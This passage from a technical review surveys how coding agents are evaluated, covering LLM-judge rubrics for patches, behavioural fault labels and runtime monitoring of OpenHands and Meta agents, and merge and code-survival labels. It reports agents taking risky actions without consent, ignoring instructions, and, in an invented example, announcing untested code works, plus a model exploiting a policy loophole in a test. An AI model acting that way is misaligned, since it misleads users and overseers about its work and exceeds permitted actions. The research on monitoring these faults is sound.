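The gap in average score between passing and failing patches was 0.480 for the weakest system and only 0.062 for the strongest, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Passing patches scored about the same on average whichever system wrote them, so the gap was smaller because the strongest system's failing patches scored higher. Faulty tests in the benchmark may explain some of this, because they are more likely to be involved in a strong system's few failures. Still, a rubric that separates a weak agent's good patches from its bad ones may be much less able to do so for strong current agents.

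### When the score and the tests disagree

Passing patches averaged 0.836 across all systems, and failing patches averaged 0.513. Of the failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch, while 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. At least half of the passing patches scored above 0.836, so at most about a quarter of the patches above that level were failures. That share would be larger for an agent that fails more often.

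In some of these cases, the tests are at fault. In the task django-16667, a date field crashed when a user entered a very large year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended the existing code for invalid dates, which returns the entered values as text. The human fix returns "0-0-0", and the tests accept only that string, although it does not appear in the issue. All fifteen systems failed the tests, but nine of their patches scored 1.0 on the checklist, compared with 0.773 for the human fix.

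Other high scores are plain mistakes. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though Python could not import the code, because a stray piece of a function definition caused an indentation error. The error was visible in the diff, but none of the criteria concerned syntax, and the judge marked every runtime criterion as met. A syntax check would have caught the error without running the project, and it would be easy to add to any rubric.

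A low score on a passing patch can be partly justified. The fix for django-14122 was supposed to stop a model's default sort fields from affecting how a database query groups its results. One patch did this but also removed the effect of sort fields that a developer had requested explicitly, a regression the tests missed. The patch scored 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the human fix. One of its failed criteria describes this regression but accounts for only 3 of the 21 points between the two patches. The two over-prescriptive criteria mentioned earlier account for another 6 points, and 7 more concern behaviour that is arguably correct in the patch.

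Raghavendra and colleagues examined disagreements between rubric scores and tests in a larger study of 100 tasks. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, they found that 54% of the failed criteria identified a substantive problem, most often a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. For example, one Django patch discards a query's sort order whenever a developer adds a computed value, even if the developer set that order on purpose. The other 46% of the failed criteria were too prescriptive, redundant or in conflict with the task. When the score and the tests agreed, 78% of the criteria were useful.

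However, GPT-5 decided which failures were substantive, and it had also been the judge that failed the patches, so it may have been biased towards its own marks. The paper reports no human check of the labels. The 54% is a reasonable sign that rubrics find real problems that tests miss, but it is not a precise estimate of how often.

### Judging again and rewriting the rubric

A model can give a different answer each time it runs, so both the marks and the rubric can vary. Gerek and colleagues measured these two effects separately on 100 tasks. For each task they took the human fix and the submissions with the lowest, middle and highest scores. The judge marked each of these 400 patches five times against the same rubric. Claude also wrote three separate rubrics for each task, and the judge marked the patches against all three.

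| | Same rubric, judged again | Rubric rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement in how a task's patches rank (Kendall's τ) | 0.960 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33–37 of 100 |

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.96 means about one pair of patches in 50 switches order, and 0.74 means about one pair in eight. The real effect of rewriting is somewhat larger, because this sample was chosen to include patches with very different scores. Across all 1,451 submissions to the same tasks, τ between rubrics was about 0.67, which is about one pair in six, and a patch's score changed by 0.11 on average.

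The mean AUC was similar for the three sets of rubrics, at 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818. A rewritten rubric is about as accurate as the old one on average, but it often misjudges different patches. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) contains similar evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 difficult test environments, and in 27 of those environments the verdict depended on which rubric the judge used.

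Anyone comparing two patches should score them against the same rubric. If they score 0.85 and 0.78 on different rubrics, the difference may come entirely from the rubrics. For the same reason, getting those scores on different tasks does not show that the first patch is better.

If a decision is close, writing a second rubric is more informative than asking the judge again. Averaging three independent rubrics should reduce the standard deviation from 0.081 to about 0.047 for roughly 50 cents more per task, although Gerek and colleagues did not test this. Comparing two agents over many tasks gives some of the same benefit at no extra cost, because each task has its own rubric and the errors partly cancel out.

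The judge's reasoning setting also affects its scores. When Gerek and colleagues switched GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to medium effort, its output grew about tenfold and its scores became less consistent. The average scores of 107 of the 400 patches changed by more than 0.10. The experiment does not show which setting is more accurate, but scores produced under different settings are not comparable.

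How clearly the criteria are written probably also affects how consistently they are marked. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 mark each criterion five times. Its marks varied on only two of 100 criteria from Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, compared with nine of 100 from the weaker Qwen3-32B's.

### Whether the marks are right

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. The task django-10914 is to change the default permissions for uploaded files, and the human fix changes one line. Twelve systems made the same effective change to the settings. Four criteria depend only on that line, yet the judge marked all four as met for five systems and as unmet for the other seven. Even among the four patches that changed nothing else, three scored 0.762 and one scored 0.238.

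The four criteria are worth 11 of the rubric's 21 points, so a correct patch lost more than half of its possible score to a single misreading. Splitting a judgement into many criteria helps less than it seems to when several of them depend on the same fact.

Such errors seem to be uncommon when the criteria are good. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 marks by humans with those of three models, on tasks that involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising code. Agreement with the humans, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. In a separate check with 1,306 marks, three judge models agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.84. The paper recommends using a fixed version of the judge when reporting scores.

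Experienced engineers wrote these rubrics, and three other experts reviewed them to remove criteria that were invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The high agreement therefore shows that models can apply well-written criteria, but it is not evidence about criteria that a model wrote and nobody reviewed.

Even a human-written rubric may not be enough for a judge to score everyday coding work as human raters do. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), which takes its tasks from real coding sessions, the judge started with the same rubric as the human raters, but its scores did not match theirs well enough. The researchers had to refine the judge's scoring instructions over several rounds before it reached human-level agreement on several parts of the rubric.

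### Whether the criteria are right

Scoring patches that are known to be good can help find bad criteria. Gerek and colleagues scored the human fix for each of the 500 tasks, and the average was 0.814. Only 59 fixes met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. The human fixes lost the most on the file change axis, which may be another sign of over-prescriptive criteria. But a failed criterion can also mean that the human fix has a real shortcoming or that the judge made a mistake, and the scores alone cannot separate these causes.

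A high score for the human fix doesn't prove that a rubric is useful, either. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran the same check on rubrics by several models, human fixes averaged 0.808 on Gemini 3 Pro's rubrics and 0.804 on Qwen3-Coder's, yet Gemini's rubrics led to a Best@16 about nine points higher. A rubric full of undemanding criteria would give every human fix a perfect score but wouldn't help choose a patch.

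Human review is a more direct check. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied bugs in Google's internal code, mostly in C++. Three of the researchers each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs, then marked 52 patches as valid or invalid. All the patches had passed the test that exposed the bug. Agreement among the three was poor, with a kappa of 0.31. Three new developers using shared, carefully revised rubrics reached 0.66. Changing the rubric changed people's verdicts, as it does models'. When the original raters switched to someone else's rubric, their agreement with their own earlier verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49.

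The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft rubrics for 50 bugs. Unlike the rubric writer used by Gerek and colleagues, the model had access to the human fix, but reviewers still had to revise 44 of the 50 drafts. With the revised rubrics, the model's verdicts on 115 patches agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.57. It accepted 93% of the valid patches, but about a third of the patches it accepted were invalid. The kappa was higher, at 0.75, on the 70% of patches where the human raters had agreed from the start, so the model did worse on the patches that people also found hard.

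Research outside coding also suggests that the criteria are a major source of error. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges were less accurate with criteria they had written themselves than with human-written ones, and that more computation did not close the gap. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that human-written criteria improved accuracy by 27% on average across 1,147 difficult comparisons.

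Gerek and colleagues used 500 rubrics that nobody reviewed in this way. They also point out that reviewing a finished rubric cannot reveal everything it leaves out. To measure omissions, experts would have to list a task's requirements before seeing the rubric.

### Remembered solutions and unfamiliar code

If Claude memorised the human fixes during training, its rubrics might only measure how closely a patch resembles them, and the good results would not carry over to private code.

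To test this, Gerek and colleagues divided the passing patches by how closely they resembled the human fix. They broke the added code into overlapping sequences of three tokens, ignoring variable names and constants, and measured how many of the human fix's sequences also appeared in the patch. They counted a patch as written differently if it contained fewer than half of those sequences, as 38% of the passing patches did. They then compared each group with the failing patches for the same tasks.

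The mean AUC was 0.872 for patches that resembled the human fix and 0.763 for the others. The gap was slightly larger on the 198 tasks that had both kinds, so differences between tasks don't explain it. The rubrics clearly do more than recognise remembered fixes, since that alone would give an AUC close to 0.5 for patches that didn't resemble the human fix.

Memory is only one possible reason for this advantage. An agent that reads the repository may think of the same obvious fix as the human developer and write its criteria around it, in which case the advantage would also exist on private code. If memory is the reason, patches that resemble the human fix would lose their advantage on private code, and the overall AUC might be closer to 0.76 than 0.83. It could be even lower, because Claude may also know other things about these famous projects that help it write good criteria for any patch.

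All twelve projects in the benchmark are written in Python, and 86% of the human fixes change a single file. Criteria about where to make a change suit a seven-line repair, but they could penalise good designs for a new feature, which can often be built in several places. The validation also used only one rubric writer and one judge configuration. Gerek and colleagues suggest a stronger test that uses new or private tasks, with several patches for each, and has developers rank the patches by how close they are to a finished solution.

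## Labelling the agent's behaviour

Wang and colleagues call their list of 24 behavioural features Critic Rubrics. Most of their data comes from people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and few of those conversations have a known outcome. Conversations without a known outcome can still help to train a critic, because a model can label the features from the conversation alone.

### From conversations to segments

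A benchmark run has only one request, so the whole run is one segment. In a real conversation, a user might ask for a new page, then a different layout, then a commit, and a single label for the whole conversation would mix good work with bad. Wang and colleagues therefore label each segment separately, and they end a segment when the agent calls a tool named `finish`. Their 38,241 conversations contain 151,837 segments, about four per conversation, with an average length of 38,000 tokens.

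The raw logs are timestamped records of calls to the model, each with its input text and output, and they do not mark these boundaries. Wang and colleagues sort the calls by time and cut the logs wherever the earlier messages no longer match those in the previous call or the agent's set of tools changes. A mismatch can occur because OpenHands has summarised old messages to save space. If that happens halfway through a long job, the job may be split in two even though the user made only one request.

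Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, had already used nearly the same unit on the same platform. They asked users for a one-to-five-star rating each time the agent stopped work. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, so labels that don't depend on users are attractive.

### The 24 features

To find the features, Wang and colleagues sampled real conversations and benchmark runs and asked two models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which behaviour separated the successes from the failures. Experts merged overlapping suggestions, split those that were too broad and tightened the definitions until the list stopped changing. Thirteen of the features are faults in the agent's work and two are infrastructure faults. o3 also assigns the labels, and the table shows how often it found each of these faults in held-out real segments.

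| Feature | When it applies | Share of segments |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instruction | The agent ignores an explicit instruction from the user or the system | 40.1% |
| Insufficient testing | It skips reasonable checks on a non-trivial or risky change | 24.2% |
| File management errors | It misplaces, overwrites or needlessly creates files | 23.1% |
| Scope creep | It adds functionality that nobody requested | 21.9% |
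| Insufficient analysis | It acts without looking at relevant code or documents | 13.8% |
| Incomplete implementation | It delivers unfinished or broken code | 13.6% |
| Insufficient debugging | It leaves a visible failure uninvestigated | 13.3% |
| Improper tool use or setup | It uses wrong commands, tools or dependencies | 9.3% |
| Misunderstood intention | It pursues the wrong goal | 7.6% |
| Risky actions or permission | It takes a risky step without consent, such as pushing to the main branch | 4.4% |
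| Insufficient clarification | It acts on an ambiguous request without asking | 4.1% |
| Loop behaviour | It repeats the same failed action at least three times | 3.0% |
| Other agent issue | It has some other fault | 0.4% |
| External infrastructure issue | The platform or network fails for reasons outside the agent's control | 1.6% |
| Agent-caused infrastructure issue | An earlier action causes the failure, such as a server left running on a port the agent needs later | 0.5% |

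The other nine features describe the user's next message. One classifies its sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The other eight record whether the user clarifies or restates the request, corrects a detail, changes direction, asks for a version-control step such as a commit, complains about slowness or excessive scope, expresses frustration, asks the agent to undo something, or raises another concern. A user who asks for a commit is probably satisfied, so not all of these eight are complaints.

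### How o3 assigns the labels

For each segment, o3 receives the agent's messages, tool calls and results, along with the user's next message if there is one. The input leaves out what happened to the pull request and how much of the code survived, because otherwise the labels might simply repeat the outcome that the critic is supposed to predict. The user's message can still reveal part of that outcome, since a request to undo the work is already a sign of failure.

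The instructions give o3 the role of an outside observer evaluating "what went wrong", which may encourage it to find faults. Two rules discourage this. For every label it marks as true, o3 must give a short reason with specific evidence, preferably a quotation of up to 25 words. When it is uncertain, it must mark the label as false.

Several labels are easy to confuse, so the instructions include rules for separating them. If the agent had the right goal but got a detail wrong, the user's complaint counts as a correction. If the agent had the wrong goal, it misunderstood the user's intention. An agent that ignores a clear instruction is at fault, but a requirement that the user adds later is a change of direction. Insufficient testing means skipping a check, while insufficient debugging means failing to investigate a problem that has already appeared.

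Four of the follow-up labels normally exclude one another. If several seem to fit, o3 chooses the first that applies in this order: change of direction, version-control request, clarification, correction. It can apply two of them only when separate parts of the message clearly fit each one.

Here is an invented example. A user asks an agent to add a CSV download to a shop's orders page, with the newest orders first. The agent reads the page's code and writes an export function that puts the oldest orders first. It never runs the function, but announces that the download works. The user replies, "Newest first, not oldest. Please also add a column for the customer's email." Under the rules above, the first segment would get these labels:

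| Label | Evidence | Visible before the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instruction | The request specifies newest first, and the code sorts the other way | Yes |
| Insufficient testing | The log contains no run of the export function | Yes |
| Correction | "Newest first, not oldest" | No |
| Change of direction | "Please also add a column" | No |

The "misunderstood intention" label stays false because the agent built the right thing with one detail wrong. The missing email column is not a fault, since the user had not asked for it. A small change in wording could alter the labels. If the user had written "newest first, as I asked", o3 could reasonably have labelled the message a restatement instead of a correction.

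### Scoring before the user replies

All eight follow-up indicators require a reply from the user, so benchmark runs, which have no replies, provide no examples of them. Wang and colleagues put sentiment in the same group, but their form for segments without a reply also includes the sentiment of the user's messages, which can then only come from the request.

A critic is most useful before the user has read the agent's work, when it can only predict how the user will respond. According to OpenHands' *Critic* documentation, the OpenHands interface can already list likely follow-up patterns next to the predicted chance of success. A warning that the user will probably want to undo the work could be valuable, but Wang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for any of the follow-up features.

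The reply also affects the labels for the agent's own faults. A complaint can help o3 spot an ignored instruction, but a critic that scores the work before the reply has to detect the problem without that help. The labelling instructions give an example of insufficient clarification in which an agent goes ahead despite unclear requirements and "is corrected later", so part of the evidence may arrive only with the reply. Poor work that got no reply may therefore have fewer labelled faults than equally poor work that drew a complaint.

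### How well a small model reproduces the labels

The trained critic has 4 billion parameters and is about 16 times as fast as o3, although Wang and colleagues timed only ten segments. Its mean AUC for predicting o3's labels on held-out real segments was 0.78 across the 13 agent faults and the two infrastructure faults. OpenHands says the released version predicts 25 features, one more than the published list.

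Accuracy varied between features. Loop behaviour was the easiest to predict, with an AUC of 0.94, presumably because the repeated action is easy to see in the log. The AUC was 0.88 for insufficient debugging and 0.81 for insufficient testing. It was 0.70 for both scope creep and failure to follow instructions, which the critic has to recognise by comparing the work with the request. Improper tool use was the hardest of the common faults to predict, with an AUC of 0.66.

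The mean gives every feature equal weight, although o3 found the most common fault in 1,423 segments and some others in fewer than 20. Weighting the features by frequency lowers the mean slightly, to 0.76. The AUC of 0.47 for "other agent issue" is based on only 13 cases and is no better than guessing.

Long segments may explain part of the difficulty with instructions. In training, the critic read at most 64,000 tokens, so longer segments lost their beginning, which normally contains the user's request. This affected more than a tenth of real segments.

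### Whether people would agree with the labels

The AUC of 0.78 measures how well the critic predicts o3's labels. If o3 mislabels a segment, the critic scores better by repeating the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the figure does not measure "human-verified correctness", and they report no human check of o3's labels. The best available evidence on the accuracy of those labels comes from studies that used other models and other labels.

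The closest of these, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. It used GPT-5.4 to extract every episode in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's work, with quotations as evidence. The researchers inspected 100 of the resulting records and found two recurring kinds of error. The model sometimes applied its own idea of good behaviour although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction, and sometimes blamed the agent without sufficient evidence in the log. A second pass by the same model then rejected 46% of all the records. Two experts reviewed a sample of the rest and judged 93% of it genuine.

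This is a reason to be cautious about Critic Rubrics. The instructions for o3 also require evidence, but Wang and colleagues describe no second pass to remove unsupported labels. Some of their labels are for faults that no user complained about, and these depend more on a model's own standard of good behaviour.

After the second pass, GPT-5.4 classified the remaining episodes about as consistently as people did. It matched the experts' agreed labels 82% of the time on average, while the two experts had matched each other 78% of the time before discussing their differences. Agreement on causes was lower, at 72% for the model and 65% for the experts. Some of the 24 features require similar judgements about causes, such as whether an agent misunderstood a request or ignored it.

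Other results are less encouraging. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared labels by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, with one person's labels on 56 steps of agent work. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.43 on whether a step involved retrieval, but only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The sample is tiny and the labels describe ordinary activities, but the low agreement is a reason not to assume that any capable model labels behaviour as a person would.

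People can review labels from the start. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding-agent trajectories, and two people checked the evidence and decided every label. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, perhaps raised by working from the same draft. Reviewing 150,000 segments this way would be very expensive, but a rough check of o3 needs far fewer segments. *SWE-chat* (2026) used 100 human-labelled examples to compare 9 to 11 models on labelling tasks such as detecting when a user pushes back.

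### Correcting faults during the run

Behavioural labels can also help an agent while it is still working. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a system at Meta that looks for a much shorter list of faults and tells the agent how to recover. They drew up the list by studying hundreds of trajectories, with a focus on those that developers had marked with a "dislike". It has three classes:

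- Specification drift means that the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody requested.
- Reasoning problems are mainly loops, in which the agent repeats itself without progress.
- Tool call failures are repeated errors in using tools, such as wrong arguments.

Nanda and colleagues used a separate prompted classifier for each fault and required a precision of at least 80%. The classifiers flagged at least one fault in 29% of nearly 43,000 trajectories from five weeks of use. They flagged ignored instructions in 16% of trajectories, while o3 flagged them in 40% of OpenHands segments. The two rates are not directly comparable because the agents, users and definitions differ, but the gap is another reason to have people check o3's most common label.

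Wink examines the trajectory at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If it finds a fault, it inserts advice, which the user does not see, into the conversation. The agent recovered 90.9% of the time in trajectories with one intervention and 79.1% of the time in those with several.

Recovery here means that the fault stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps, whether or not it completed the task. A language model judged this, and the researchers checked only "tens" of its judgements by hand and found a precision of 86%. Some agents would have recovered without advice, as Nanda and colleagues noticed when advice arrived late.

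Comparisons with a control group show much smaller effects than a 90% recovery rate suggests. Wink's checks found a fault 18.6% of the time when it only monitored the agent, compared with 15.1% when it also gave advice. In a 15-day trial on live traffic, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Developers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. These gains are still worth having at Meta's scale.

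Nanda and colleagues contrast Wink with SWE-PRM, which Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2025 and tested on controlled benchmarks. SWE-PRM also assesses intermediate steps during a run, using a list of common inefficiencies that includes redundant exploration, loops and failure to stop.

OpenHands now uses its critic in a similar way. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes running it while the agent works, to catch loops and misunderstood tasks before the agent submits any code. The published AUCs suggest that it will be better at catching loops (0.94) than misunderstood tasks (0.76).

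### Good results from messy work

An agent can take wrong turns and still produce a good patch, so grading its behaviour risks penalising work a user would accept. It may also find a solution the grader did not expect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the policy, although its solution was better for the user.

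In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for poor process in successful benchmark runs. For each of 47 tasks, they merged several passing runs into a map of known good routes. They then scored other runs by how closely they followed the map and how directly they moved from exploring the code to editing and checking it. Fixed rules classified each action, and their labels matched the consensus of five engineers and two models on 94% of a sample.

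Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 scored low enough for Sahoo and colleagues to call them "Lucky Passes". Fifteen of these, about one in eight, were penalised for taking a different but valid route. Another 41 had made only a partial fix that the tests missed, so in those runs a poor process did accompany a poor result. A program assigned these categories, so the counts are approximate. The method also needs several successful runs of the same task, which a team rarely has for new work.

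Users may care more about the result than about how the agent reached it. Chen and colleagues found that changing the agent's underlying model changed user satisfaction by 6 to 8 percentage points, while showing users the agent's plan changed it by about 3. This evidence is indirect, because changing the model also changes how the agent works. They also predicted star ratings from 15 features, including several of the agent faults in Critic Rubrics. The best correlation was only 0.29, though this was higher than large models achieved by reading whole sessions. The most important features were the user's sentiment and whether the agent had pushed code.

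Behavioural labels can still be useful when they aren't used to judge the work. Wang and colleagues' critic predicts success separately, so a messy run can still get a high score. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the labels cover essentially 100% of segments, including those with no known outcome. The labels can also distinguish between runs with the same outcome, such as two patches that fail the tests when one agent had found the faulty code and the other never came near it. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores whole trajectories against weighted criteria partly for this reason. The labels can also help developers choose a remedy, since an agent stuck in a loop needs different help from one that skipped its tests.

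The objection is stronger when a single label decides what happens next. OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)* documentation describes an optional mode in which the agent must resume work if the predicted probability of any one fault exceeds 75%, even when the overall score is acceptable. Faults such as insufficient testing are much less clearly associated with failure in real work than on benchmarks, so the agent will probably spend some of these extra rounds on work the user would have accepted.

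## Labelling what happened to the code and training the critic

Behavioural features describe how the agent worked, but a critic also has to learn which work turned out well, so Wang and colleagues looked at what happened to the code. They could link only 9,750 of their 151,837 segments (6%) to a pull request with a known outcome, and only 5,349 (4%) to a measure of how much of the code survived.

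The numbers are low partly because many requests produce no code. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 logged coding sessions, the most common specific request was to explain existing code, at 18% of prompts. Even when there is code, it can be hard to trace back to the segment that produced it.

### From pull request to segment

A pull request contains commits, or saved sets of changes, and one conversation with an agent can produce several commits. Wang and colleagues trace each pull request to its commits, and each commit to the segment that made it.

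The merge label is 1 if the project merged the pull request and 0 if it did not. Every segment linked to the pull request gets the same label, even if a later segment discarded its code, so there are fewer independent merge decisions than labels. The 1,547 segments in the test set all have a merge label, but they come from only 386 conversations.

Code survival gives each segment its own score:

survival = lines still present in the final merged change / lines added or modified

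Both counts cover all the commits attributed to the segment. In the earlier CSV download example, suppose the agent's first commit adds 40 lines. The user then asks to list the newest orders first and add an email column. In the second segment, the agent rewrites 8 of the 40 lines and adds 12 more, and the result is merged into the project.

| | Lines committed | Lines in the merged change | Survival | Merge label |
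|---|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Second segment | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

A program finds a segment's commits by searching the output of the agent's tools for commit identifiers, the long codes that the version-control system git assigns. An identifier can also appear when the agent reads the project's history, so the program looks for evidence that the agent made the commit. This evidence can be a message git prints when it creates a commit or moves a branch forward to newer commits, or a line in the commit that credits OpenHands as co-author. The identifier must also match one in the pull request's list of commits.

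If the evidence is ambiguous, the segment gets no survival label, because a wrong link would teach the critic to credit or blame it for someone else's code. The segment can still contribute to training through its features. The rules can still produce wrong links, because Git also prints the branch message when an agent downloads a commit that the user has just added to the same pull request. The agent could then get credit for the user's work.

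The program counts a line as surviving if the merged change contains the same text in the same file, with the same type of change. If someone moves a function to another file before the merge, all its lines count as lost. A common line such as `return None` may count as surviving because an identical line appears elsewhere in the file.

### Merges as a measure of quality

Projects reject pull requests for many reasons. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 717 agent pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. Two people classified each one, and they agreed closely (a kappa of about 0.90 for the rejections).

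| Why the project rejected the pull request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer reporting that the change did not work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow reasons, such as a duplicate, a newer replacement or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

If the unexplained rejections have the same mix of causes as the explained ones, nearly half of all rejections are poor evidence that the code was bad. A critic trained on merge labels would still treat all of them as failures.

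Positive labels have problems too, because the merged code may not be entirely the agent's. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers asked for revisions or added their own commits in 15.4% of the merged pull requests. These changes often dealt with missing tests, build settings or project conventions. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked who wrote the substantive changes in 325 merged agent pull requests. The agent alone wrote them in 67% of the pull requests, the agent and a person both contributed in 22%, and a person alone wrote them in 6%. The remaining 5% were unclear.

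Revision before a merge is also normal for human-written code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 45% of 475 merged pull requests made with Claude Code changed between submission and merge, compared with about 42% of human ones. A merge label gives the agent's first attempt full credit even if it needed revision.

Some merges also involve little scrutiny. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review, so a merge of one of these may only mean that nobody objected.

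Merge rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study counts. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed agent pull requests in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. The projects merged 77% of them overall, from 38% for Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues started from the same public collection, AIDev, but included other languages and left out pull requests without human comments. They found merge rates of 54% for Devin and 71% for Codex, a gap of 17 points instead of 52.

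Part of the remaining gap may come from how people use the two agents. According to Rahman and colleagues, a developer reviews Codex's work before opening the pull request, while Devin opens its own. Some of Codex's failures therefore never become pull requests, so they don't count against it.

### Survival as a measure of quality

When segments are labelled by code survival, those in the same pull request can get different labels. Survival also seems to reflect users' reactions better than merging does. Wang and colleagues found that corrections and requests to undo work were more strongly associated with low survival than with a failure to merge.

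But lines can disappear for reasons unrelated to their quality. In the CSV example, suppose 2 of the 8 rewritten lines had the wrong sort order, and the other 6 changed to make room for the email column. Most of the loss then comes from a new requirement. Unlike the survival score, the behavioural labels distinguish a correction from a change of direction.

An agent can also lower its own score by committing early. If it commits 30 lines and then rewrites 10 of them in a second commit during the same segment, it has committed 40 lines, of which 30 remain. Its survival is 0.75, even though the user kept everything it delivered. With a single commit at the end, it would have scored 1.

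*SWE-chat* shows how much this choice can affect the figures. It uses sessions logged with developers' consent to compare the code agents wrote with the code that reached users' commits. Overall, 59.4% of the agents' code survived, or 65.4% if agents' rewrites of their own code don't count as losses.

A high survival rate can also mean that nobody checked the code closely. In sessions where the agent wrote almost all the committed code, 65.0% of its output reached a commit, compared with 55.9% when the user wrote some of it too. The researchers say the agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the users may have checked it less. The commits from those sessions also introduced about three times as many security warnings per line, so it is hard to take the higher survival rate as evidence of better code.

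### After the merge

Wang and colleagues don't count changes made after the merge. If a bug in the CSV export appears a month later and someone rewrites the function, the segment keeps its score. Studies that follow code after the merge give some idea of what the label misses.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line that later changed, they identified the commit that changed it and classified the commit's purpose, mostly with rules based on its message and the files it touched. They compared agent and human code within the same project.

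The main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly agent lines and human lines change. A ratio above 1 means agent lines change sooner. For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. For corrective changes, which are mainly bug fixes, it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

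The overall rate of change therefore did not show the difference in why code was changed. Survival before the merge has the same problem, because it also counts every change alike. Later bug fixes involve few lines, so counting them would barely alter most survival scores, but it could matter for a critic that counts a single lost line as a failure.

Xia and Miller also found that each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about a 6% increase in how often agent lines changed, relative to human lines. This is only a correlation, but it supports giving less weight to merges that nobody reviewed.

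Rahman and colleagues found a more favourable result for agents. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, so every line had at least five months to change. When each pull request had equal weight, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93), meaning that agent code changed later than human code in the same project. When each line had equal weight, a few very large pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer significant. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a difference that was not significant.

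*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tests how much such choices matter by analysing the same code in 88 ways, varying, among other things, how to follow a line, what counts as a change and how to weight the data. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, these choices changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction. For Devin, they determined whether its code appeared to change sooner than human code. The researchers also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and found that the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits. The 49% higher rate of corrective changes is therefore a plausible warning, but not a settled figure.

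Following the code for longer would not automatically give a better label, because some files change often whatever their quality. In *Will It Survive?*, a simple model using only a file's size and recent changes reached an AUC of 0.78 when predicting whether someone would later modify it, compared with about 0.70 for the best models that read the code itself. A critic trained on survival over several months might partly learn which files change often.

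### Segments without a label

The labelled segments are not a random sample of the work people do with agents. If a user throws away a segment's code before any commit, the segment gets no survival label because there is no commit to trace. In *SWE-chat*, users chose not to commit about 30% of the agents' code. Some of the clearest failures are therefore likely to be missing from the survival labels.

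The method also depends on who runs git. If the agent edits the files but the user commits them from another window, the agent's log has no record of the commit. Users who let the agent handle version control are probably overrepresented, and they may trust it more or give it different tasks.

This selection may help explain why most of the labels are successes. At least 3,673 of the segments with a survival label, more than two thirds, have a survival of exactly 1. A critic that uses these labels is therefore trained on more examples of work that users kept than of work they rejected.

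o3 has already labelled the behavioural features of segments with and without an outcome label, so comparing the two groups would take little extra work. If insufficient testing or misunderstood requests were much more common in the segments without an outcome label, we could infer little about their outcomes from the labelled ones. Similar rates would still not prove that the outcomes were similar.

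### Training on every segment

The 4-billion-parameter critic starts from an open model, Qwen3-4B. An added output layer produces one probability for each feature and one for success, rather than text. OpenHands reports that training adjusts all of the model's parameters, not just this new layer.

The critic's input is the segment's messages, tool calls and results, and descriptions of the agent's tools. The released version accepts up to 256,000 tokens, but training used only the last 64,000 tokens of any segment longer than that.

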